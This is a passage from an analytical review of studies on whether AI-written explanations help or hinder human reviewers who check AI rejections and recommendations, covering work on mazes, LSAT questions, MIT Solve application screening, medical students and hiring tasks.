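*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking a system against the risk of following it. In five experiments, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some received only the AI's answer, and others also received an explanation.

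With easy mazes, the explanation didn't change how often people accepted a wrong answer. With harder mazes, people who had the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who had only the answer. Overreliance also fell when the researchers made the explanation easier to follow, and when they paid more for a correct answer. In the last experiment, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations of harder mazes.

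An explanation helps when checking it takes clearly less effort than doing the task again. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this accounts for some of the disappointing results in earlier research. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage. Reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so participants had little reason to read the explanation.

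The same trade-off applies to a pile of rejections. In the example of 10,000 applications, there is one false rejection in every 92 rejected files, and judging a file from scratch takes three minutes. Suppose that checking the stated reason takes 20 seconds. The reviewer can then get through 92 files in about 31 minutes instead of 4.6 hours. She won't find every mistake this way, however. If a quick check exposes half of the false rejections, she spends about an hour for each one she finds. If it exposes only a tenth of them, she spends over five hours, and would have done better to read whole files. Checking reasons is the faster way to find false rejections when the share it exposes, $q$, satisfies

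$$q > \frac{\text{time to check the reason}}{\text{time to judge the file}} = \frac{20}{180} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

This assumes that a full reading catches every mistake, which overstates how well full reading works. Even so, a reviewer who is well above the threshold may leave most false rejections uncorrected. If $q$ is a third, she finds mistakes three times as fast, but 67 of the 100 suitable people stay rejected.

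### Reasons that let a reviewer verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model works. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

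One review compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The tasks in those five were mazes, trivia, factual questions answered from Wikipedia, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat both the person and the AI. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

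The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. The tasks also differ in other ways. All five successes involved questions with demonstrable answers, while the failures include pretrial detention, lending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment. Screening looks much more like the second group, because no explanation available today can prove that an applicant would have done the job badly.

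In their maze example, if the AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can follow it to confirm the claim. But if the path runs into a wall, there may still be another way out. A rejection is more like the claim that there is no way out. A short reason can't verify it, because the reviewer would have to rule out everything else in the file that might make the applicant suitable.

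Reasons seem useful to a reviewer because she only needs to find the 100 bad rejections, not confirm the 9,100 sound ones, and one line of a résumé can be enough to disprove "licence not shown". But this works only for reasons that make a specific claim about the file. "Limited leadership potential" is hard to disprove with any single line. If a reason is true but the model gives it too much weight, the reviewer will confirm it and probably leave a suitable person rejected.

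### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to ask how much an explanation could possibly help. Let $s$ be the truth about a case, such as whether the applicant is suitable, let $a$ be the reviewer's decision, and let $u(a,s)$ be how good that decision is given the truth. Someone who sees information $V$ and makes perfect use of it can expect to score

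$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

For each thing this ideal reviewer might see, she picks the decision with the best expected result, and the formula averages over everything she might see. Now write $X$ for the file, $\hat{Y}$ for the system's verdict and $Z$ for the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

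The explanation is worth nothing to the reviewer. The software calculates it from the file and the verdict, which she already has, so it adds no information about the applicant.

Explanations may help because real reviewers don't always use all the information in a file. A reviewer with three minutes may not notice a detail on page four, or may notice it and not realise that it matters. An explanation can help her use that detail. It can also give her facts she hasn't seen, if the model draws on records that she would otherwise have to look up.

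Designers can test an explanation by first having people decide without it. They can then calculate how much better an ideal reviewer could do with those decisions ($A$) and the explanation ($Z$) than with the decisions alone, $R_{A,Z} - R_A$. If the difference is close to zero, the explanation adds no useful information that people's own decisions don't already reflect. Any benefit would have to come from prompting them to make better use of the file.

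Guo and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did this badly on their own, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the improvement that the text made possible. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most readers can tell this without help, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of two.

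The fake-review result is weaker support for giving reasons than it first appears, because highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for random highlights, 3 to 10 points, overlaps the one for real highlights, 7 to 13. So most of the gain may not have come from what the highlights showed about the AI. Any highlighting may make people read more carefully, or it may make the AI look more competent so that they follow it more, which would have raised their accuracy. Fok and Weld list the same experiment among those in which people with explanations failed to beat the AI alone.

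Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld about verification, arguing that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. For example, a figure showing that the system is often wrong doesn't settle any single case, but it may prompt people to rely more on their own knowledge. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Guo and colleagues count any improvement over how people perform without the explanation, whereas Fok and Weld require the person and the AI together to also outperform the AI alone. An organisation that only wanted agreement with the system wouldn't need a reviewer, so a reviewer whose job is to catch the system's mistakes has to meet Fok and Weld's tougher standard.

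The choice of $u$ also matters a lot for rejections. If $u$ is plain accuracy, even a perfect explanation could add only 1.1 points to the score of a reviewer who confirms every rejection unread. If missing a suitable applicant is instead 50 times as bad as reinstating an unsuitable one, confirming everything does an average of 0.54 units of harm per file, where one needless reinstatement does 1 unit, and a good explanation could prevent much of that harm. An organisation that evaluates its explanations by overall accuracy is likely to conclude that they are useless, even if they help reviewers find suitable applicants who were rejected.

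### A success with written explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for giving reviewers the system's reasons. The researchers gave 80 science and technology students ten difficult logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Every student saw answers from the language model ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose questions so that six of these answers were right and four were wrong. They randomly split the students into four groups of 20. One group saw only the answers, and the other three also saw something else.

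| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the model's narrative explanations did far better than the rest and were the only group to beat the model's own 60%, a result known as complementary performance. They accepted more of the model's correct answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had merely made the model more convincing, these students should have accepted more of its wrong answers.

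Most of the improvement still came from students agreeing with the model when it was right. Each group gave 200 answers, and the students who saw the model's explanations got 48 more right than those who saw only its answers. Of those 48, 32 came from accepting the model's correct answers and 16 from correcting its mistakes. The second figure depends on just four questions, with 20 students in each group. The paper also has the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake in one of them. Even with the best explanations available, students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

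The LSAT task resembles screening in some ways. Students read a text and an argument about it, and had to decide whether the argument was sound. A grant reviewer does something similar when a system rejects a proposal because its conclusion doesn't follow from the planned experiment. But a careful reader can work out the right answer to an LSAT question from the text, whereas a reviewer can't work out from an application whether someone will do a job well. The LSAT explanations therefore probably came close to letting students verify the answers.

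A reviewer of rejections also sees errors far less often than the students did. The students saw a wrong answer four times in ten, were paid for each correct answer, and stopped after ten questions, while she has thousands of files to review. If she matched the students' best rates, she would reinstate about 48 of the 100 suitable applicants, along with nearly 1,000 unsuitable ones. But she would probably learn to override the system much less often, and we can't tell from this experiment how many of the 48 she would then miss.

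Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In an experiment with 27 students, the students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment with 100 students, the group that saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for a group that saw probabilities instead, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

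Checking a verbal account of a visual pattern may take too much effort, which would fit the maze results. But the puzzle experiments also used older models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the explanations' quality.

### What clinicians ask for

People who would have to use these systems generally want reasons. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights, and 79% thought that relying on it too much puts patients at risk.

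In interviews, 11 clinicians compared pairs of mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation, and two wanted a short message with the link. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so the preference may not be for the explanation itself.

These answers are about trust, and a reason can raise trust whether or not the system is right. If fewer than half of the clinicians think AI is reliable, and their system is in fact unreliable, an explanation that wins them over does harm. Several of the clinicians did want reasons so that they could check the system, and one emergency doctor described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". But the survey couldn't show whether they would check on a busy shift, and only 22 of the 57 had ever used AI in their clinical work.

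One of the HIV-care staff told Wu and colleagues that they would open the explanation if the system's risk level differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. Others wanted reasons they could act on. For instance, if homelessness accounted for much of a patient's risk, they could ask a social worker to look for housing. Some had no interest in the weight of each factor.

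Opening explanations only after a disagreement saves a lot of time and suits a clinician who knows the patient. It suits a reviewer of rejections less well, because she usually sees the verdict before forming her own impression. She would also never open the explanations for false rejections that looked reasonable at first sight, which may well be the ones she most needs help with.

### A proposed design for GP triage

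General practices in England received 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, about three times as many as two years earlier. Some practices may use AI to rank such requests by urgency. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, argue that explanations in this setting should help clinicians match their trust to the system's reliability, and should not try to persuade them. They propose that the screen show:

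- a short list of the main reasons for treating a case as urgent, such as warning symptoms
- an indication of how uncertain the system is
- a prompt marked "override required" in high-risk borderline cases
- safety-netting text, which tells patients what to watch for and when to seek help again, consistent with the stated reasons

They also want explanations to be stable, so that two nearly identical requests don't produce different reasons.

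Giving reviewers the system's reasons helps mostly because reasons are quick to check. A doctor can compare three symptoms with a patient's message in seconds, and the override prompt directs her attention to the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous. But the list of reasons for urgency is least informative when the system wrongly ranks a patient low, because it will then contain few reasons or none. Showing what the system looked for and didn't find would help. If a patient writes about a feeling of pressure in the chest and the screen shows "chest pain: none reported", the doctor can see the mistake immediately.

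Nobody has shown that the design works. Alamoudi and colleagues discuss a review of 22 studies of AI triage, of which 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three were about primary care but used invented cases or interviews, so none of the 22 tested AI triage on real patients in general practice.

### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

One clinical study seems to offer much stronger evidence. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians overrode 73.9% of the AI's diagnoses when transparency was minimal, 49.3% when it was moderate and 14.9% when it was highest. They conclude that better explanations make clinicians more willing to accept an AI's diagnosis.

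No clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. The researchers had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce diagnoses for 6,689 heart and circulation cases from the records of a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The model also rated its own confidence and its own transparency. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score, and the researchers counted it as overridden if the score fell below a threshold:

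$$S = w_c \times \text{confidence} + w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_l \times \text{length}.$$

Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matched the one in the patient's record, and the length score is higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The weights and the threshold both depended on the model's transparency rating, with a threshold of 0.70 for low transparency, 0.65 for moderate and 0.55 for high.

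A diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.80, a similarity of 0.30 and the full length score of 1 is treated differently depending on its transparency label. With the low-transparency label, it scores 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.57, which is below the 0.70 threshold, so the formula overrides it. With the high-transparency label, it scores 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.69, which is above the 0.55 threshold, so the formula accepts it. The researchers therefore built an advantage for transparent diagnoses into the rule before they measured that advantage.

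The labels also followed the strength of the evidence. Yu and colleagues explain that the model's ratings depended on whether the records contained supporting data and how ambiguous they were. The top category combined high explainability with high confidence. Two-thirds of its diagnoses had a confidence of 90–99%, while more than half of the minimal-transparency diagnoses had a confidence of 70–79%. Among diagnoses with a confidence of 80–89%, the override rate fell from 55.4% at the lowest transparency level to 42.3% at the highest. That is a drop of 13 points instead of 59, and the different thresholds could account for it.

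The paper's figures are not entirely consistent either. For minimal transparency, the text reports 99 overrides out of 157, which is 63%, but a table lists 116 out of 157, which does give 73.9%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated its own transparency, and they plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of real doctors. They will need to change the formula before they can use it on new patients, because it can't calculate similarity until someone has recorded the right diagnosis.

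## The case that written reasons persuade more than they inform

In Yu and colleagues' study, a formula decided which diagnoses to override. People decided whether to override an AI in an experiment at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that finds and funds social enterprises. The 228 participants passed or failed real applications, and the researchers varied whether they saw no AI recommendation, the AI's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with a written rationale. The rationales made people accept more of the AI's rejections, but their decisions were no better than with the verdicts alone.

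Results like this lead some researchers to think reviewers may be better off without persuasive prose. Their argument requires only that the prose sways reviewers whether or not the rejection is right, so it holds even if the prose is accurate.

### The experiment at MIT Solve

MIT Solve had over 2,200 applicants for its 2024 competitions. Its staff normally screen out about half of the applications before outside judges score the rest. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describe how they picked 48 of the 531 applications to that year's health-equity competition at random. Solve's screeners work down five questions and fail an application at the first "no":

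1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the applicant have at least a prototype?
3. Does the project address the competition's question?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

Solve's staff regard questions 2, 3 and 4 as objective because the answers are matters of fact, and questions 1 and 5 as subjective because the answers depend on opinion or gut instinct.

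The language model GPT-4 judged every application on each question separately, using some of Solve's past decisions as examples. It wrote a rationale of around 200 words and then gave a percentage chance that the application met the criterion. If any of the five percentages fell below 75%, it recommended failing the application. Lane and colleagues chose that cut-off because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications, and they call it somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 applications.

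The screeners were 72 experts, who worked for Solve or reviewed for it, and 156 others, most of them business undergraduates. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in a random order, and screened 5 to 15 applications in each. The bare verdict showed them the AI's "pass" or "fail" on each of the five questions, and the rationale condition added its reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. Everyone had the full application and could open an AI-written summary of it, even in the condition without recommendations. Altogether they made 3,002 decisions, or about 63 per application.

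In three of the four sessions, software also recorded mouse clicks, which the researchers used as a rough measure of how closely someone examined an application.

### Where the rationales changed decisions

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Screeners without AI help never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often decisions would have matched it anyway.

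| AI's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective question | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective question | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

When the AI recommended failing an application on a subjective question, adding a rationale raised agreement with the AI by a further 12 points. Experts were no more resistant to this than students. The rationale made no significant difference to agreement when the AI recommended passing an application or failing it on an objective question.

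Without AI, screeners passed 76% of the applications that the AI would have failed on subjective grounds. In interviews, some said they gave applicants the benefit of the doubt when they had no clear objective reason to reject them. A rationale can supply that reason, so it had the most effect where unaided screeners disagreed most with the AI, which is also where an organisation most needs a reviewer.

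The contrast between subjective and objective failures is less secure than the 12 points. Lane and colleagues could randomize who saw a rationale, but not which applications failed on which grounds. The agreement rates imply that about 17 of the 28 failed applications failed on subjective questions and about 11 on objective ones, and the two groups may well differ in other ways. The verdict alone had also raised agreement on objective failures to 82%, which left less room for a rationale to raise it further.

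The mouse data are harder to interpret. Among people who saw a rationale for an objective failure, those who clicked more were more likely to override the AI. About 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the application, relative to the pattern among people without AI. For subjective failures, the researchers found no such tendency with rationales, and people who saw only the verdict were more likely to fail an application the more they clicked. Lane and colleagues suggest that people given only a verdict on a subjective question search for the reason behind it, while those given a rationale don't need to. That is plausible, but the screeners chose how much to click, and someone who already doubted an objective failure may have clicked more to find grounds for passing the application.

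### How the findings changed between versions

The researchers have reported the experiment more than once, and their conclusions about quality differ. The early version includes a supplementary comparison with outside judges' ratings, in which people who saw bare verdicts selected better applications than either other group. In a 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report instead that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and that rationales did not improve on bare verdicts. They add, more tentatively, that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

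Press accounts from August and September 2026 describe a newer version. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality and narrative explanations did not. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, compares screeners' decisions with a benchmark set by four human experts. With rationales, screeners advanced fewer applications that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected "substantially" more that the experts would have advanced. Neither account gives a figure for this increase. Both describe all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds were outside Solve's circle of experts, and most of those were undergraduates.

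In all three versions, rationales were no better than verdicts alone. The versions differ on whether rationales were better than no AI. The claim that rationales increase false rejections matters most for screening, but so far it relies on second-hand reports without figures.

A false rejection here also means a disagreement with four experts, because nobody funded the rejected projects to see how they would do. Solve also wanted some extra rejections, because screeners without AI passed 68% of the applications, far more than the half or fewer that it could take forward. Screeners passed 62% with bare verdicts and 57% with rationales. Anyone who becomes stricter will make more false rejections and fewer false passes, even if bad arguments don't particularly sway them. To show that rationales damage judgement, the researchers would have to show that people became worse at telling good applications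 from bad ones. Their account of "productive overrides", in which someone correctly rejects the AI's advice, suggests that this happened. Wright quotes them as finding that narratives suppress such overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

MIT Solve still uses AI. In a summary of its *generative ai for philanthropic workflows whitepaper*, it reports that its tool halved screening time in 2025, when it received more than 2,900 applications. It also reports that AI help brought reviewers' evaluations closer to experts', especially for novices, but warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve staff write that they aren't ready to use AI rationales in feedback to applicants.

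### Plain wording was enough

Researchers had similar doubts about older kinds of explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) summarised several experiments in which people given wrong advice by an AI made worse decisions, on average, than they would have made alone, even when the advice came with an explanation. Language models made it possible to generate explanations in any style, including a persuasive one.

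Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether an explanation's style matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only these, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

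More persuasive wording did not make people follow the AI more, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had predicted greater reliance and lower accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Mild persuasion had a similar effect that was not quite significant. The effect weakened with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing, and people in that group also took much longer to decide. An organisation therefore can't rely on a neutral tone to keep explanations from swaying reviewers, since only neutral text clearly increased reliance.

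It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. Let $c$ be the share of predictions that are right, and let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ be the increases in how often people follow right and wrong predictions. With only two possible answers, accuracy changes by

$$c\,\Delta_R - (1-c)\,\Delta_W.$$

If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. The gain disappears only if reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to follow. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and a two-point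 gain would be easy to miss in groups of this size, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors.

### Medical students and a fluent adviser

An experiment with medical students more clearly separates the benefits of explanations from the harm. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, one of which was right. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without an explanation, and could divide the points again. The advice was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions by themselves.

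When the advice was right, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points. When it was wrong, explanations lowered it by 4.9 points. Because the advice was usually right, the average effect was still positive:

$$0.734 \times 6.3 - 0.266 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

Khanna and colleagues also inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was, their "revealed trust", from how far they shifted their points. When the AI explained its advice and the advice was right, the students behaved as if the AI were right 88.2% of the time, which is 15.2 points above its actual accuracy. When the advice was wrong, they behaved as if it were right 79.2% of the time, which is 6.2 points too high. The paper reports the 15.2-point figure as a finding about "physicians", although the participants were students and the figure applies only to cases where the advice was right. Explanations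 raised revealed trust by 4.3 points, so they seem to account for only part of the overestimate, and the students apparently overrated the AI's advice even without them.

Khanna and colleagues blame the explanations' uniform quality. A careful reader who sees an explanation $e$ should update the odds that the advice is right according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid e)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{right})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

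The last fraction compares how often such an explanation accompanies right and wrong advice. If the model writes equally convincing text in both cases, the fraction is 1, and a convincing explanation should not change the reader's opinion of the advice. Moving from 73% to 88% multiplies the odds by nearly three, as if convincing text accompanied right advice nearly three times as often as wrong advice. That might be a reasonable assumption about people, who often hesitate or hedge when they are bluffing, but a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

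Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't protect the students from misleading explanations. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues think the explanation replaced doubt with false certainty. Able students who were suitably unsure of themselves, the kind of people an organisation would probably want as reviewers, lost the most from explained errors, at 12.4 points. Weak, overconfident students gained 9.9 points overall.

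These figures show both a benefit and a harm from explanations. In the example of 10,000 applications, 9,200 are rejected, and 98.9% of those rejections are right. If the same effects held there, a reviewer who read explanations would reinstate about 570 fewer unsuitable applicants, but would also leave about five more of the 100 suitable ones rejected. Overall accuracy would rise by about six percentage points. The explanations would do more harm than good only if missing a suitable applicant were over a hundred times as bad as reinstating an unsuitable one. But an organisation that employs a reviewer specifically to find false rejections would find fewer of them, even as its accuracy figures improved.

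### When the reviewer knows something the system doesn't

A reviewer may also have information that isn't in the system's data, such as an impression from a phone call or knowledge of a local employer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasoning.

The researchers recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. A formula with some randomness determined which candidates were worth hiring, based on ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with fit weighted most heavily. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates without the fit rating and 20 more with it. The AI never had the fit rating, and the researchers told participants this before the second 20. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then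 saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no reasoning with the recommendation, while others saw a brief or long version.

When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points without the AI's reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning crowded out what people knew.

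The loss is real but perhaps smaller than it looks. The 18.2 and 15.0 points are improvements over accuracy on the earlier 20 candidates, for whom people and the AI had the same information. Visible reasoning modestly raised accuracy on those candidates because it led people to follow an AI that was better than they were. The improvement with visible reasoning is therefore smaller partly because it started from a higher baseline.

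Chen and colleagues rule out some easy explanations for their result. Participants had made their own decisions before seeing the AI's answer, so it couldn't have shaped their first impressions. They also knew exactly what the AI was missing, and shortening its reasoning barely helped. The participants weren't professional recruiters and received no feedback, but people who review rejections seldom get feedback either.

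### Why a rationale may persuade

The most common explanation for why written reasons persuade is their fluency. According to Wright, the newest version of the MIT Solve study describes an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it. Some evidence suggests that the content hardly matters. Bona et al. (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, compared real explanations of forecasts with placebo text and traced the gain in confidence to the mere presence of text. In another task, reading an explanation cut accuracy from 30% to 15%. But the readers in those tests were language models, so the results may not hold for people.

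Written reasons may be more persuasive when they are consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the AI when its rationales were persuasive and consistent with one another across the five questions. A reviewer could easily treat several matching criticisms as independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. If they agree, they are right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time. If one copies the other, the figure stays at 70%. GPT-4 answered each of Solve's five questions separately, but the same model read the same application each time, so one misunderstanding could make several answers wrong. Agreement among its answers is therefore probably much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

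Rejections may also be easier to defend than approvals. According to Okoone, the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting an application commits the organisation to nothing, while a reviewer who approves a failure may have to answer for it. An AI rationale gives the reviewer a justification she can sign without writing it herself. If the justification for a rejection is wrong, she is unlikely to find out, because nobody normally learns how a rejected applicant would have done. This account fits the MIT Solve results, in which rationales increased agreement with subjective rejections but not with approvals. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, for example by asking some reviewers to defend their rejections and others to defend their approvals.

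Time pressure could produce much the same pattern without any psychological weakness. If each of the five rationales ran to 200 words, reading them all would take about four minutes at an ordinary speed. Solve's screeners had two and a half minutes for everything, so they couldn't read the rationales and also check them against the application. A sensible person with too little time may decide that reading the AI's summary of the problems is the best use of it. In that case, more time might restore some of the screeners' independence, whereas teaching them about fluency would do little.

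### Bare verdicts persuade too

Supporters of giving reasons can reply that most of the persuasion comes from the verdict. At MIT Solve, agreement with the AI rose from 54% to 73% when people saw only its verdicts, and adding rationales raised it by two more points. Even for subjective failures, the verdict accounted for 20 of the 32 points by which agreement rose. If an organisation removed the rationales, reviewers would still follow the system much of the time, but they would have no argument to check for faults.

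This reply is correct about agreement, but agreement with a good recommendation is desirable. In the early and latest versions of the study, verdicts alone improved decisions, and adding rationales removed the improvement. If people had merely deferred to the machine in both conditions, decision quality should have been about the same.

The argument that a bare verdict leaves nothing to contest applies only weakly to the MIT Solve experiment, because the screeners saw a separate "pass" or "fail" for each of the five questions. Someone who saw "fail" beside the question about a prototype could search the application for one. The verdicts were in effect reason codes, so the experiment compares short reasons with long ones more than it compares reasons with no reasons. The short ones did better, but the experiment can't show what would have happened if people had seen only "reject".

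Giving reviewers something to contest doesn't guarantee useful overrides either. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment on predicting people's occupations. Explanations that highlighted gendered words made people override the AI more often, but those overrides were no more accurate than others.

### When a reason can inform

Explanations did help the students who answered law-school logic questions with ChatGPT-5. That experiment was much smaller than the MIT Solve and medical-student experiments, so part of its result may be luck. The tasks also differ in ways that could explain much of the difference in results.

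A wrong answer to a logic question requires a bad step in the argument, so the explanation is likely to look different when the answer is wrong, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is no longer 1. But when GPT-4 rejects a good application as not worth a reviewer's time, everything it writes about the small team and the unproven market may be true, leaving the reader no false step to find.

Even when a question has a definite answer, people may lack the knowledge to check an explanation of it. Each of the medical students' questions had one correct drug, but many of the students didn't know enough about how the drugs work to check the explanation. It cited the patient's actual test results, which the students could confirm, but they couldn't confirm the conclusion based on those results.

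It also matters whether the reader has information that the model lacks. With the logic questions, the students and the AI had the same text. In the hiring experiment, people knew the most important fact about each candidate and the AI didn't have it, so attending to the AI's reasoning drew their attention away from better evidence. In this respect, a reviewer who has only the file is like the logic students, while a hotline worker who has just spoken to the caller is more like the hiring managers.

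The models also differ. MIT Solve used GPT-4, and the student-performance and medical experiments used GPT-4o, both much older than ChatGPT-5. A better model might write explanations whose flaws are easier to see. Khanna and colleagues instead expect better writing to make wrong advice more convincing. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts on newer models, found the output similar and doubted people would react very differently, but they didn't repeat the experiment.

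Another part of the problem may be that a rationale for a rejection normally argues only for rejecting. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which evidence on both sides of a claim reduced overreliance on wrong predictions.

On Solve's form, these differences would favour giving no written reason for question 5 and a short one for question 2, such as "no prototype found". A screener can refute that reason with one photograph of a working device.

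## The case for making reviewers weigh the evidence themselves

Even a short reason such as "no prototype found" reveals the system's verdict, and the screener then has to argue against that verdict to reach a different one. At MIT Solve, most of the rise in agreement with the AI came from the verdict alone. Some researchers therefore want the system to withhold its verdict, present evidence for and against each outcome, and leave the conclusion to the reviewer.

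### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a version of this that he calls evaluative AI. He describes two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it and any alternative you propose, but never gives an answer. Of more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster, though they might have chosen differently if they had 9,200 files to clear.

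Miller argues that experienced people usually start with a hunch and look for evidence that supports or undermines it. A recommendation interrupts this process and also makes them work out whether the machine's reasoning is sound. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

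Take the maintenance applicant with nine years of experience, no licence and an employment gap. A reviewer would handle her file differently under the two approaches:

| Step | Recommend and explain | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening screen | "Reject", with a score of 48 against a cut-off of 60 | The file, with no verdict or score |
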